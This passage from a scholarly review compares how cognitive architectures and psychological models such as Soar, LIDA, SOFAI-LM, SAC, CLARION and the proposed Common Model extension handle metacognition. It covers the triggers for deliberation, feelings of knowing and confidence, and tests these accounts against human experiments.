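ACT-R has no exact counterpart to this mechanism. Its rules can respond to a failed retrieval by starting a calculation. But Laird notes that no ACT-R buffer records the outcome of rule selection, so a rule cannot respond to the fact that no other rule matched. The Common Model of Cognition has no separate module for metacognition, though some researchers have proposed adding the capacity.

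Impasses do not explain how people come to doubt an answer they already have. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) study how people answer the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people say two, without noticing that Noah built the Ark. A Soar model with a rule that proposes "two" would also select it and carry on. An impasse could arise if the model's rules also proposed another answer and gave no basis for choosing between them. This resembles the conflict between intuitions that De Neys describes. But a rule that ranked one answer above the other would remove the impasse completely. Soar either reaches an impasse or does not, whereas uncertainty in De Neys's model comes in degrees.

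LIDA, which Stan Franklin and his colleagues developed at the University of Memphis, can delay an action it is able to perform. Its treatment of voluntary action follows William James, who wrote in 1890 about lying in bed on a cold morning. James thought the idea of getting up was enough to make a person do so unless a contrary idea, such as the cold of the room, held her back.

In LIDA, one small process proposes an action, and the system broadcasts the proposal to all the others. This starts a timer. If no process objects before the time runs out, LIDA adopts the action. If one objects, the timer stops, and other processes can support the proposal or suggest an alternative.

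LIDA avoids the circularity as long as objections arise automatically, as they do when a process responds to a particular kind of content. For example, a process that responded to errors about who built the Ark could object to "two". That objection would have to be available before the system deliberated, just as De Neys's theory requires a competing intuition. LIDA adds a role for time, since a slow objection may arrive after the system has already acted.

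### SOFAI: calling a slow solver

SOFAI ("slow and fast AI") comes from artificial intelligence research rather than from attempts to model people. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026) describes its three parts. Fast solvers, which usually learn from data, propose a solution to every problem and estimate their confidence in it. Slow solvers reason with explicit symbols. A metacognitive controller decides whether to accept the fast solution or call a slow solver. The system can also train the fast solver on the slow solver's solutions, so that it gradually needs to deliberate less.

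The controller's decision depends on the quality of the proposed solution, the solvers' past performance and the resources available. Past performance matters because a solver's reported confidence may be too high. If a fast solver reports 90% confidence but has been right on only half of similar problems, there is good reason to call the slow solver, unless time is short or a mistake would do little harm. The controller only reads a few stored numbers, so it doesn't have to deliberate about the problem to decide whether deliberation is needed, but inaccurate numbers can lead to the wrong choice.

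One version, from a 2025 article by Francesco Fabiano and others, combines a language model that proposes plans with a traditional symbolic planner. Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) say in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* that this combination performed better overall than any single solver.

Their own system, SOFAI-LM, replaces the symbolic planner with a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate steps. It also changes the trigger, so that the controller checks whether the fast model's answer is correct instead of using the model's reported confidence. If the answer is wrong, the controller describes the errors and prompts the fast model to try again. It calls the reasoning model when the attempts run out or stop improving.

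One of the two tasks was to colour the points of a network so that linked points had different colours. The controller scores a colouring by the fraction of links it gets right, and accepts only a score of 1. In an example with 10 points and 12 links, the fast model's first attempt gets four links wrong (although the printed feedback mentions only three), scoring 0.67. In one continuation of the example, a second attempt fixes those links but gets another wrong, scoring 0.92. The example allows only two attempts, so the controller then calls the reasoning model.

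The other task was to repair programs that each contained one deliberately introduced bug. The controller ran each repaired program on hidden tests and accepted it only if it passed them all. In the main comparison, the fast model was IBM's Granite 3.3 with its reasoning mode off, and the slow model was a small version of DeepSeek R1.

| Task | SOFAI-LM | Reasoning model alone | Minimum sent to the slow model |
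|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring networks of 25 points | 42% | 2% | 58% |
| Repairing Python programs | 70% | 37% | 30% |
| Repairing C++ programs | 73% | 40% | 27% |

The last column gives the minimum share of problems that went to the slow model. The controller accepts the fast model's answer only if it is correct, so every problem that SOFAI-LM failed to solve must have gone to the slow model, as did any that the slow model solved. Khandelwal and colleagues say that the system calls the slow model only when necessary, but in the colouring task it was needed for more than half of the problems.

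The slow model also seems to have contributed little there. In a comparison of feedback types, Granite's best success rate on networks of the same size was 42%, the same as the whole system's. Most of the gain over the reasoning model probably came from allowing the fast model up to 15 attempts, with an exact list of its errors after each one. The reasoning model on its own had no such help, and a fairer comparison would have given it the same feedback. Both models are also small, with about 8 billion parameters, so the 2% is weak evidence about larger reasoning models.

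Khandelwal and colleagues report that SOFAI-LM took less time than the reasoning model alone on both tasks, and much less on the colouring task. Their evidence on the speed of the feedback loop itself is harder to interpret, because they describe the reasoning model as faster on average and then conclude in the same paragraph that repeated attempts by the fast model take much less time.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether the slow model should see the failed attempts. It did better with them in the debugging task, but in the colouring task it did better with only the original problem. They suggest that a failed repair may need only a local change, while a faulty colouring may need to be redone from the beginning. A controller therefore has to decide what to pass to the slow model as well as when to call it.

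SOFAI-LM's trigger avoids circularity because checking a colouring is much easier than finding one, just as adding up the two prices is an easy way to check an answer to the bat-and-ball problem. The debugging task avoids circularity because someone had already prepared tests with the correct outputs, so the system received outside feedback, which is one of De Neys's easy cases. This is less interesting because people deciding whether to trust an intuition usually have no such tests.

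### Evidence from people

Khandelwal and colleagues measured how many problems their system solved and how long it took. They did not try to match human errors, hesitation or changes of mind, and a system that succeeds by making 15 attempts with perfect feedback would be an unlikely model of that behavior. Soar's impasses and LIDA's objections are parts of general architectures, and a model that uses them can perform a task well even if people start deliberating for different reasons. Researchers have tested De Neys's trigger more directly, by changing people's uncertainty and by fitting models to their answers.

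*What makes us think it through?* reports four experiments, with about 1,200 people in total, that used manipulated feedback about people's performance on problems such as the bat-and-ball problem. Negative feedback lowered people's confidence and made them take longer. In the two experiments that used the two-response method, it also made them more likely to change their first answer. People's confidence immediately after the first answer, which the feedback had affected, predicted whether they would change that answer and whether they would spend longer on the second.

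This is good evidence that low confidence leads people to reconsider, but it doesn't show where confidence normally comes from, because the experimenters caused much of the change in confidence. *Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation* tested the earlier part of De Neys's account, that conflicting intuitions produce the uncertainty. The 263 participants used group sizes and a description of a person to judge which group the person belonged to. Some descriptions suggested one stereotype and others two conflicting ones. With more conflict, people took longer, felt less confident and paid more attention to the group sizes.

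However, longer response times may not mean that a separate process has started, since a single process could also take longer to decide between two closely matched answers. Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025) compared these two explanations in *Computational models of dual system reasoning* by fitting six models to data from two-response experiments. In each model, evidence for the right and wrong answers builds up separately, and the first to reach a boundary determines the response.

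The simplest model uses the same settings for the fast answer and the considered one, so it has no switch from intuition to deliberation. In other models the settings change between the two answers, sometimes by an amount that depends on the person's confidence in the first. For example, a less confident person might require more evidence before giving a second answer. Purcell and colleagues compared the models using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra settings. The simplest model scored best for about 70% of people, while the model in which confidence changes the amount of evidence required did better for a minority.

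These results are preliminary, and Purcell and colleagues were still checking whether their method could recover known settings. But the results suggest that a theory of the answers, times and confidence ratings may not need a trigger for most people in these experiments. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, reached a compatible conclusion in a 128-person experiment comparing the effects of different instructions about how to decide.

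The simplest model has more difficulty with the feedback experiments, in which lowering people's confidence changed what they did next. A model with fixed settings cannot represent that effect, but one whose boundary depends on confidence can. In a later preprint, *Computational Models of Dual-Process Reasoning*, Purcell, Beucler and De Neys found that all the models reproduced the main patterns in bat-and-ball data, and that even the simplest captured many of them. Ordinary two-response data may therefore not be enough to identify the trigger, and modellers would learn more by fitting the same six models to experiments that manipulate confidence.

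## Feelings of knowing and confidence read from activation

A quiz contestant who presses the buzzer before she has the answer must have some sign that it is in her memory. The simplest theory is that this sign is the answer's activation, which already helps determine whether she can retrieve it and how quickly. High activation could also indicate, before she retrieves it, that an attempt is likely to succeed. Lynne Reder of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues turned this idea into a model and tested it on people doing arithmetic.

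### Choosing between memory and calculation

*To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) describes the first experiments, which Reder and Frank Ritter published in 1992. People saw a problem such as 23 × 14 and had 850 milliseconds to say whether they would retrieve the answer or calculate it. Those who chose to retrieve then had 1.4 seconds to start answering, and those who chose to calculate had 20. The scoring heavily rewarded correct retrievals. The same problems recurred, so people gradually learned the answers.

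People could generally retrieve the answer when they had said they would, and generally could not when they had chosen to calculate. But Reder and Ritter found a way to mislead them in the second experiment, in which people practised 18 problems over 200 trials. Half were multiplications, and half used an invented operation called "sharp". To find 52 # 34, for example, one adds the tens digits (5 + 3 = 8) and the units digits (2 + 4 = 6), multiplies the two sums together and then by 3 to get 144, and keeps the last two digits, 44.

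Reder and Ritter then mixed in problems with the operation switched. Someone who had practised 23 × 14 might see 23 # 14, whose answer she had never learned. People chose to retrieve the answer just as often for the switched problems as for the ones they had practised.

### From the question to the feeling

Schunn and colleagues explain this mistake with a model called SAC, short for "source of activation confusion". It is not an ACT-R model, but its memory works in a similar way. Every number, operation, problem and answer has a node, and links connect each problem to its parts and its answer. The model chooses in four steps:

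1. The problem on the screen activates the nodes for its two numbers and its operation by 50 units each.
2. Activation spreads from each of these nodes to all the problems that contain it, and stronger links carry a larger share.
3. The model adds the activation that reaches each problem to that problem's base level, which rises with practice and fades with time.
4. The model compares the most active problem with a threshold, and chooses to retrieve or to calculate.

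The last step involves chance:

Probability of choosing to retrieve = N[(A − T)/σ]

Here A is the activation of the most active problem, T is the person's threshold, and N(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. The amount of noise, σ, is 45 for everyone.

Suppose each number belongs to two practised problems, each operation belongs to ten, and all links are equally strong. A problem that a person has seen ten times, once every 15 trials, has a base level of about 24. The table shows the model's predictions for someone with a threshold of 79.

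| Problem on the screen | From the numbers | From the operation | Base level | Total | Chooses to retrieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 × 14, practised | 50 | 5 | 24 | 79 | 50% |
| 23 # 14, new | 50 | 0 | 24 | 74 | 46% |
| 23 × 31, new, but with both numbers familiar from other problems | 25 | 5 | 24 | 54 | 29% |

Each operation is linked to so many problems that any one problem receives very little of its activation, so changing the operation hardly affects a problem's total activation. When 23 # 14 appears, 23 × 14 is still the most active problem in memory. The model uses that activation without checking whether the operation matches, so familiar parts produce a false feeling of knowing.

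In SAC, estimating whether retrieval will work requires no search beyond the retrieval attempt itself. Activation has to pass through the problem's node to reach the answer, and the estimate is available at that point.

Schunn and colleagues tested the model by giving it each person's problems in the order that person had seen them. It accounted for 85% of the variance in people's choices in Reder and Ritter's second experiment, and 82% for the switched problems alone. Much of this fit came from the thresholds, which the modellers fitted separately to each person. When they shuffled each person's predictions across trials, keeping only the overall tendency to retrieve, the model still accounted for 54%. A rival model, in which people chose to retrieve more often as the experiment went on, accounted for 71%. But its predictions do not depend on the problem shown, so it cannot explain why the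 familiarity of a switched problem affected people's choices.

### Familiar questions or fragments of answers

People who chose to retrieve an answer to 23 # 14 might have begun to recall the answer to 23 × 14. Their feeling of knowing would then come from that answer, even though it was wrong for 23 # 14.

This would fit the theory that the psychologist Asher Koriat presents in *How Do We Know That We Know?* (1993), in which the feeling of knowing comes from searching for the answer. The search brings up fragments and associations even when it fails, and the more that comes to mind, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling. Koriat argues against the older idea that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory. He compares such a monitor to the directory of a computer disk, which shows whether a file exists without opening it.

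In Koriat's theory, wrong fragments can also strengthen the feeling of knowing. Suppose someone tries to name the principality between France and Spain, and can recall only that it ends in "-stein". She is thinking of Liechtenstein, and the answer is Andorra, but the fragment may still make her feel that she knows the name. If people usually retrieve more about things they know than about things they don't, the feeling will be a fairly good guide to what they know.

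Schunn and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effects of the question from those of the answer. A quarter of the trials used problems that people seldom had the chance to answer, because on about five presentations out of seven the screen went blank as soon as they had chosen between retrieval and calculation. These problems became familiar while people learned little about their answers. If the feeling of knowing came from fragments of an answer, the blank-screen presentations should have had no effect.

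Among the 20 people whose data the researchers analysed, extra presentations made people more likely to choose retrieval but no faster at answering. After allowing for the total time spent on each problem, the researchers found that people were as ready to choose retrieval for the seldom-answered problems as for the others. SAC, with new thresholds but otherwise the same settings as before, accounted for 69% of the variance in all choices and 49% for the seldom-answered problems.

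This is good evidence that a familiar question can produce a feeling of knowing, but the answer may also contribute. In the regression on all the problems, each presentation that people answered raised the log odds of choosing to retrieve by 0.144, and each unanswered one raised them by 0.051. SAC treats the two alike. Schunn and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra time people spent on problems they answered. Their analysis of the seldom-answered problems supports this explanation, because more answers to those problems went with fewer choices to retrieve.

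Their second experiment tested whether the effect would last for a day. People practised one set of problems on the first day and another on the second, when they also saw switched versions of problems from both days. They chose to retrieve as often for switched versions of the second day's problems as for the practised ones, although they knew the answers to only about 3% of the switched problems, compared with 36% of the practised ones.

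The evidence for the previous day's problems is weaker. The effect of practice was not significant for the whole group, and was only marginal after the researchers left out seven people who chose to retrieve either very rarely or very readily. Schunn and colleagues rely more on another analysis, in which choosing to retrieve the answer to a problem on the first day predicted the choice for its switched version, but actually retrieving the answer did not. But this analysis seems to have pooled the problems of all 25 people. Someone who readily chooses to retrieve on one day will probably do so on the next, whatever the problem, and that alone could produce much of the correlation.

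Other experiments used priming, in which people see an item beforehand so that it comes to mind more easily. Reder found in 1987 that priming the words of a question increased the feeling of knowing without helping people answer. In 1990, Jameson and colleagues found that priming the answer helped people recall it but did not change the feeling. Both results favour SAC. But in some of their 1992 experiments, Schwartz and Metcalfe found that priming the answer did increase the feeling.

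Koriat's theory explains feelings of knowing during a search better than SAC does. People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often report how many syllables it has, and Koriat found that incorrect information people retrieved also affected their feeling of knowing. SAC bases its estimate on the activation of the question, so such fragments would not change the estimate. After reviewing both kinds of evidence, Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Optimal Metacognitive Control of Memory Recall* that familiarity may matter more at the start of a search and progress towards the answer later on. This is plausible because Reder and Ritter measured the feeling within 850 milliseconds, while many other researchers have measured it after people had tried and failed to recall the answer. Koriat also includes activation from the words of the question among the cues people use,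 so his theory can accommodate some of the evidence for SAC.

### Confidence and the activation of goals

ACT-R modellers have proposed a similar source for people's confidence that they are doing the right thing. Altmann and Trafton, in *Memory for goals*, treat a goal as an ordinary item in memory. Its activation fades, but cues in the situation can prime it. Suppose someone filling in a long form thinks of the next step once and then takes a phone call. Under ACT-R's usual equation, the step's activation is −0.35 after two seconds and −1.70 after 30. With a retrieval threshold of −1 and noise of 0.4, her chance of remembering the step falls from 84% to 15%, unless something on the form reminds her.

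*A Goal Activation Account of Confidence Judgments* (2020), a dissertation from George Mason University, proposes that people base their confidence on this activation. Rival theories list dozens of features of memory that might influence confidence, which makes it hard to predict what a new experiment will find. By contrast, the goal activation account clearly predicts that an interruption should lower confidence, because the goal has faded and the previous step no longer primes it. *Interruptions Reduce Confidence Judgments* (Zish, McCurry and colleagues, 2017) describes such a drop.

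The dissertation also reports "confidence carryover", in which a person's confidence at one point in a task is related to their confidence at the next. Many models treat successive judgements as independent. *A Memory for Goals Account for Priming in Confidence Judgments* (Zish, Aguiar and McCurry, 2018) explains carryover by priming between the steps of a procedure. But *Confidence carryover during interleaved memory and perception judgments* (Kantner, Solinger and colleagues, 2018) describes carryover in tests where the items come in random order, so one item is not a step towards the next. Priming between goals does not readily explain carryover in those tests, and whatever does explain it may also be at work in procedures. The dissertation's third study found that people's strategies matter too, which no existing model of confidence covers.

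ACT-R's rules cannot read activation directly, so the proposal also needs another way for activation to influence what the person says. A quick retrieval means high activation, so retrieval time could be a basis for confidence in an answer. But it could not explain a feeling of knowing after a failed retrieval, because standard ACT-R reports every failure after the same delay.

### How long to keep searching

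In 1992, Costermans and colleagues asked people general knowledge questions and found that they took longer to give up when they felt they knew the answer. The feeling may have kept them searching. But they reported it only after they had given up, so they may instead have inferred from their long search that they must have known the answer.

Callaway and colleagues built a model in which the feeling does guide the search. Recall is a noisy process that moves towards an answer in steps of a tenth of a second, faster on average for stronger memories. The person recalls the answer when progress reaches 1. A second process observes the progress and estimates the strength of the memory:

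Estimated strength = (z/a + m/b) / (t/a + 1/b)

Here z is the progress so far and t is the number of steps. The variance of progress from step to step is a, while m and b are the mean and variance of strength across memories in general. The estimated strength is the model's feeling of knowing. With the values that best fit people's data (a = 0.0193, b = 0.0346 and m close to zero), progress of 0.3 after one second gives an estimated strength of 0.028, and at that rate recall would take another 2.5 seconds. The same progress after three seconds gives an estimate of 0.010, and recall would take another seven seconds.

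The model keeps searching as long as the expected reward is worth the expected cost, taking into account that it can stop later. It predicts that people recall strong memories quickly but are slow to give up on them. They give up sooner on a very weak memory because its weakness soon becomes clear, whereas a stronger one can seem promising for some time before the search fails.

In the first experiment, 506 people saw 40 picture-word pairs for two seconds each. They then tried twice to recall the word for every picture, which gave the researchers a measure of memory strength before the main test. In the main test, a correct word earned three cents and a wrong one lost one cent. People could skip a picture at no cost, and they earned a bonus for speed whether they answered or skipped. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after answering, and their feeling of knowing on a similar scale after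 skipping.

People recalled a word about 0.24 seconds faster for each extra point of confidence, and took about 0.39 seconds longer to skip a word for each extra point of feeling of knowing. The earlier attempts gave the same pattern. People were about a second faster to recall words they had got right both times than words they had failed to recall both times, and 0.4 seconds slower to skip them. A version of the model that stopped searching at random times could not reproduce the slower skips, whatever its settings. Standard ACT-R would not reproduce them either, because it uses a fixed time for failure. The researchers had measured memory strength in advance, so a long search cannot have produced the measure.

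The second experiment gave 501 people pairs of pictures and let them recall the word for either picture in a pair. They saw one picture at a time and pressed keys to switch. People spent more time on the picture whose word they knew better. Excluding the last look in each trial, they stayed about 0.1 seconds longer if they had always recalled the visible picture's word before, and left about 0.4 seconds sooner if they had always recalled the hidden one's. These differences arose before people recalled a word in that trial, so they are better evidence of monitoring during the search than a rating given afterwards.

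Neither experiment shows what people were monitoring. To keep the mathematics manageable, Callaway and colleagues gave the model direct access to its own progress, but they consider such perfect access implausible in people. Their participants might have relied on partial recall, the picture's familiarity, or the memory of having succeeded or failed with it earlier.

### Monitoring without awareness

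Reder and Schunn argued in 1996 that metacognition does not imply awareness. In their view, people can monitor their memory and choose a strategy without knowing that they are doing so or what their choice depends on.

The arithmetic experiments support the second part of this claim better than the first. Familiar numbers influenced people's choices even when those numbers were misleading. At the end of Schunn and colleagues' second experiment, 10 of the 25 people said they had noticed the switched problems. These ten chose to retrieve for 30% of the switched problems from the day before, compared with 28% for the others, so noticing the switch did not seem to make them less likely to choose retrieval. But nobody asked people as they chose whether they felt that they knew the answer, so they may have been aware of the feeling but not its cause. They also often reported using patterns of their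 own to decide, so they were at least partly aware of the process.

SAC also supports the thesis in a different way. It reproduces most of people's choices between retrieving an answer and calculating it by comparing an activation with a threshold, and nothing in the model represents the person as having a feeling. The choice therefore does not require such a representation, although people may have one.

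It is less clear that SAC's activation is about memory. Activation predicts whether a person can retrieve the answer because practice usually strengthens both the problem and its answer. But the number of trials since the start of the experiment also predicts retrieval, and a trial count is not a judgement about memory.

A judgement about memory should at least be able to be wrong about memory. If activation in SAC represents a judgement that the answer can be retrieved, that judgement is wrong for 23 # 14. If it represents only a judgement that the question is familiar, it is right, because both numbers are familiar, and the mistake is the decision to retrieve. The equations are the same under both interpretations. Researchers face a similar problem with animals that decline difficult trials, because the animals may be reacting to the stimulus rather than to their own uncertainty.

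How people learn to use the activation could help decide between the two readings. People who raised their thresholds after failed retrievals and lowered them after successful ones would be treating familiarity as evidence about whether they can retrieve an answer. SAC's thresholds are fixed, though Schunn and colleagues suspect that people's thresholds shifted between the two days. An experimenter could make most familiar problems unanswerable for a while and tell people whenever they failed. If people soon stopped relying on familiarity, they had probably been using it as a sign of what they could retrieve. If they kept choosing to retrieve, familiarity would look more like a trigger for a habit.

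Confidence can also become more closely tied to what determines recall. Jang, Wallsten and Huber, in *A Stochastic Detection and Retrieval Model for the Study of Metacognition*, assume that a person samples the strength of a memory once to retrieve it and once to judge it, and that the correlation between the two samples can be anything from zero to perfect. They compared people who had already taken a test with people who had not, and concluded that testing most likely strengthened this correlation. This change suggests that people do not simply read their confidence off the quantity that controls retrieval.

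Callaway and colleagues' model more plausibly represents memory than SAC does, because it separates the progress it measures from the strength it infers. Its measurement of slow progress can be correct even when its estimate that the memory is weak is wrong. But Callaway and colleagues point out that a system could behave the same way without estimating strength, by stopping whenever its progress fell below a boundary. People could learn the approximate boundary by trial and error, so their search times do not show whether they represent the strength of a memory or only react to slow progress.

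## Explicit reasoning about one's own thinking

A feeling of knowing can keep someone searching for a name without any reasoning. But people can also reason about their own thinking as they do about anything else. The quiz-taker might remember that she often confuses two novelists, suspect that she is doing so again, and check the name against another book she has read. To do this, she needs facts about her own mind as well as about novels.

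Cognitive architectures support explicit reasoning about their own thinking in two ways. CLARION and MIDCA, an architecture for autonomous agents, each have a separate monitor that observes ordinary cognition and adjusts it. Other architectures use a single system that reasons about itself whenever facts about its own processing enter working memory.

### Separate monitors

CLARION's metacognitive subsystem receives information about the other subsystems through a monitoring buffer. *Modeling Meta-Cognition in a Cognitive Architecture* (Sun, Zhang and Mathews, 2005) describes the buffer's sections, which record how well the action and reasoning subsystems are performing and learning, and cover both the rules and the networks in each. The metacognitive subsystem can use this information to set a new goal, change what counts as a reward, hide irrelevant inputs, choose a method of reasoning,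 or alter settings such as the learning rate. In the sugar factory, for example, it could respond to a run of bad recommendations by giving the rules less weight. Like the other subsystems, it has two levels, so some of its regulation can be implicit.

MIDCA's monitor works more like a second agent. According to Nolte and colleagues, MIDCA acts in the world through a cycle of six phases (perceive, interpret, evaluate, intend, plan and act) and records the input and output of each. A metacognitive cycle with the same six phases works on that record. If an agent looking after plants had the goal of watering a dry one but its planning phase produced no plan, the metacognitive cycle would compare this result with the expected one, set a goal of correcting the problem, and plan a remedy. To save effort, MIDCA first uses statistical methods to detect anomalies, and only then tries to explain them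 from the record.

*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) describes separate monitors as running in parallel with ordinary reasoning. But Nolte and colleagues find that the two alternate in MIDCA, so a separate monitor doesn't have to run at the same time as the reasoning it monitors.

If thinking needs a monitor, the monitor may need one too, so some designers have added more levels. The SALS architecture has five layers, and each of the upper ones monitors the layer below. KS02, designed to survive attacks on its own software, has two monitors that check each other. Its designers admit that a faulty monitor cannot detect the other's attempts to repair it, so a third monitor would have to detect them.

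This regress is not a serious objection to having just one monitor, because not every monitor needs its own monitor. A thermostat can regulate a boiler without a second thermostat regulating the first. But Nolte and colleagues also cite evidence that people can evaluate their own metacognitive judgements, for example by asking whether their confidence is usually justified. A model of people would therefore need either another level or a monitor that can examine itself.

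### Why the right answer felt colder

CLARION's monitor has an advantage over MIDCA's as a theory of how people monitor their own thinking, because Sun and colleagues compared it with human data. They simulated an experiment, published by Janet Metcalfe in 1986, in which 134 psychology students tried to solve a puzzle in a story. Every ten seconds, the students wrote down how "warm" they felt, from 0 (no idea of the solution) to 10 (certain they had it). Forty-three students found the right answer and 44 gave a wrong one.

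As they approached the solution, the successful students gave lower warmth ratings than the students who were about to give a wrong answer. One would expect the successful students to have felt warmer. The difference in ratings was significant for the last rating before the answer and for the last two together, but not for the last three (p = 0.09).

Metcalfe's explanation was that some students thought of several plausible solutions and had to compare them, which made them less certain but more likely to choose well. Students who thought of only one solution had nothing to compare it with, so they felt confident in an answer that was often wrong.

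CLARION represents warmth as the relative strength of the leading conclusion, which is its own strength divided by the total strength of all the conclusions:

RSᵢ = Sᵢ / (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ)

Suppose that the lights go out in a story. One reader thinks of a power cut (strength 0.8) and barely considers a blown fuse (0.2), so the relative strength of the power cut is also 0.8. Another reader takes three explanations seriously, with strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Her best explanation is stronger than the first reader's, but its relative strength is only 0.375, so she feels colder.

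In the simulation, the metacognitive subsystem first excludes irrelevant information, such as the time and place of the experiment, and selects a method of reasoning. The reasoning subsystem then draws conclusions from rules of the form "if this event happens, that might be the answer", and the monitoring buffer records the relative strengths of those conclusions. When the goal is to report warmth, a rule in the action subsystem reads the number from the buffer. When the goal is to solve the puzzle, another rule reports the strongest conclusion if its relative strength is above 0.5.

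| Average warmth in the simulation | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last rating | 3.30 | 5.09 |
| Last rating | 3.33 | 5.24 |

The simulated people who found the right answer gave colder ratings, as the real students did. Sun and colleagues say that the simulation captured the data "rather accurately", but they don't give the students' average ratings, so readers can't compare them with the averages in the table. The statistical tests allow a rough comparison. Whether the answer was right accounts for about 18% of the variation in the students' last ratings and 24% in the model's, so by this measure the model's effect is about the right size.

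The explanation is weaker than the match, because Sun and colleagues built the important difference into the model by giving some simulated people many rules and others few. Each rival conclusion adds to the total strength, so having more rivals almost guarantees a lower relative strength. The model also had to find the right answer more often with more rules, which the arithmetic does not guarantee. But that result depends on which rules the modellers supplied, and they describe the rules only in general terms.

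The threshold for reporting an answer raises another difficulty. If a warmth of 3.3 stands for a relative strength of 0.33, the simulated people who solved the puzzle were still far below the required 0.5 at their last rating and had barely progressed since the previous one. The relative strength of the leading conclusion must then have risen above the threshold quite suddenly. That would suit a puzzle that people solve by insight, but Sun and colleagues do not describe how it happens or how they converted relative strength into ratings.

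An easy and more direct test of Metcalfe's explanation would be to ask people, at some of the clicks, to list the solutions they are considering. If the explanation is right, people with longer lists should feel colder and succeed more often. If those who succeeded felt colder even when they had only one solution in mind, relative strength could not fully explain their ratings.

Sun and colleagues argue that ACT-R would have difficulty reproducing the result. They are right that an ACT-R model's rules could not access its calculation of how strongly its conclusions compete. But the model could get similar information by retrieving possible solutions one at a time and lowering its rating whenever it found a plausible rival. If each retrieval and the rules that handle it took 0.4 seconds, as in the model of 2 + 2, the model would have time for 25 retrievals between clicks. The warmth ratings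 therefore do not show that people have a separate monitor.

They also consider the objection that a theory explains more if it derives metacognition from ordinary mechanisms than if it adds a subsystem for it. They reply that simplicity is no advantage if the theory cannot account for most of what people do. That is reasonable, but one simulation with hand-picked rules does not show that CLARION can account for most of it either.

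### One system that reasons about itself

Laird, Christian Lebiere, Paul Rosenbloom and Andrea Stocco explain metacognition using the ordinary mechanisms of the Common Model, which draws on ACT-R, Soar and Sigma. They propose that reasoning about one's own thinking uses the same rules, memories and 50-millisecond cycles as reasoning about anything else. "I struggle with maths" is stored in memory like any other fact, and a rule can respond to it once it reaches working memory.

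The system can reason only about what is in its working memory. It cannot look through its long-term memories to see what they contain or how active each one is. Laird and colleagues accept this limit on its self-knowledge in exchange for speed and consistency with neural models of memory.

They propose adding three things to the Common Model. One is a set of process-state buffers, where each module records its own condition. The buffer for memory might indicate that a retrieval has failed, that the answer starts with "A", or that the answer is probably in memory although the system has not found it. The buffer for vision might signal surprise.

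These reports cover only the present, so the proposal also includes an episodic memory, which automatically stores what has been in working memory and in what order. A system with such a memory can go back over a problem and find the step where it went wrong.

The last addition is a way to mark imagined situations. A chess player who imagines moving her queen has to apply her usual knowledge of chess to the imagined board without responding as if she had really moved the queen. The architecture therefore has to represent the imagined board in the same form as the real one while keeping the two distinct.

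Laird and colleagues illustrate the proposal with Wordle, a game in which players have a few guesses to find a five-letter word:

1. The agent knows some of the letters and asks its memory for a word that fits. Memory returns "tripe", and a process-state buffer reports that the word is uncommon.
2. The agent tries to remember an occasion when "tripe" was the answer. It finds none, perhaps because it has played hundreds of similar games, but the buffer reports that the word is very familiar.
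3. The agent reasons that an uncommon word would be familiar only if it had come up in the game. It concludes that "tripe" was probably a past answer, rejects it, and looks for another word.

The agent reasons about its own memory only in the second and third steps and returns to the game as soon as it rejects the word, all without switching from one system to another.

The agent could easily be wrong, since it might have seen "tripe" on a menu the day before or tried it as a guess in a game with a different answer. People made a similar mistake in Reder and Ritter's experiments, when familiar numbers made them feel that they knew the answer to 23 # 14. But the Wordle agent has both the familiarity and its own conclusion in working memory, so it can check whether something else explains the familiarity. SAC can't do this because it only compares activation with a threshold.

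Another example from Laird and colleagues is a one-armed robot that puts five leftover items in a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for each one. After an instructor tells it to do better, it replays its actions from episodic memory and finds that it kept closing the door only to open it again. It then imagines being back at that point with food still on the counter, and learns not to close the door. The instructor's comment prompts this reflection, and Laird and colleagues expect much of what people know about their own minds to come from sources such as other people, books and the results of their own actions.

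### Practice and its limits

The unified design is attractive partly because a system can learn to monitor itself the same way it learns anything else. *The Computational Mechanisms of Detached Mindfulness* (Conway-Smith and West, 2024) applies this idea to a therapeutic technique in which people observe small changes in their emotions without reacting to them. A beginner stores the therapist's instructions as facts and has to retrieve each one to follow it. With practice, production compilation would make the monitoring fast and automatic.

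Conway-Smith and West's account of why the technique relieves distress is less convincing. They suggest that people react to sadness with despair because the sadness seems constant for the 50 milliseconds that a rule needs to respond. Training supposedly lets people perceive changes too rapid for any rule to respond to. But the rules that detect the changes would presumably need 50 milliseconds too. They do not test the idea.

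### What ACT-R, Soar and Sigma already have

All three architectures already have parts of what Laird and colleagues propose.

| | ACT-R | Soar | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from modules with buffers, such as memory | yes | yes | yes |
| Report on the choice of rule or action | no | yes | yes |
| Report on how desirable the situation is | no | no | something similar |
| Separate episodic memory | no | yes | no |
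| Built-in way to mark imagined situations | no | yes | yes |

Like Soar, Sigma opens a substate at an impasse, and both can use substates to imagine possible moves. ACT-R has no equivalent signal about its procedural memory. To represent an imagined situation, its modellers have to reserve particular slots in a chunk and write rules that treat those slots differently. ACT-R and Sigma each have a single declarative memory, which can store some past events but does not do everything an episodic memory does.

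Soar has the fullest set, but its record of its own thinking is incomplete. Nolte and colleagues report that its episodic memory leaves out substates, because the system can reconstruct them from what it stores. It also leaves out earlier retrievals from this memory, because including them would make the record extremely large. A Soar agent would therefore have to rebuild much of its earlier reflection on a problem in order to review it.

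Laird and colleagues present no experiment or simulation, and they do not specify how a module would determine what to report. For example, a process-state buffer could report a feeling of knowing based on the familiarity of the question, as in SAC, or on fragments of the answer, as in Koriat's theory. Because the proposal allows either, experiments that distinguish between the two theories cannot support or undermine it until someone specifies how the module produces its report.

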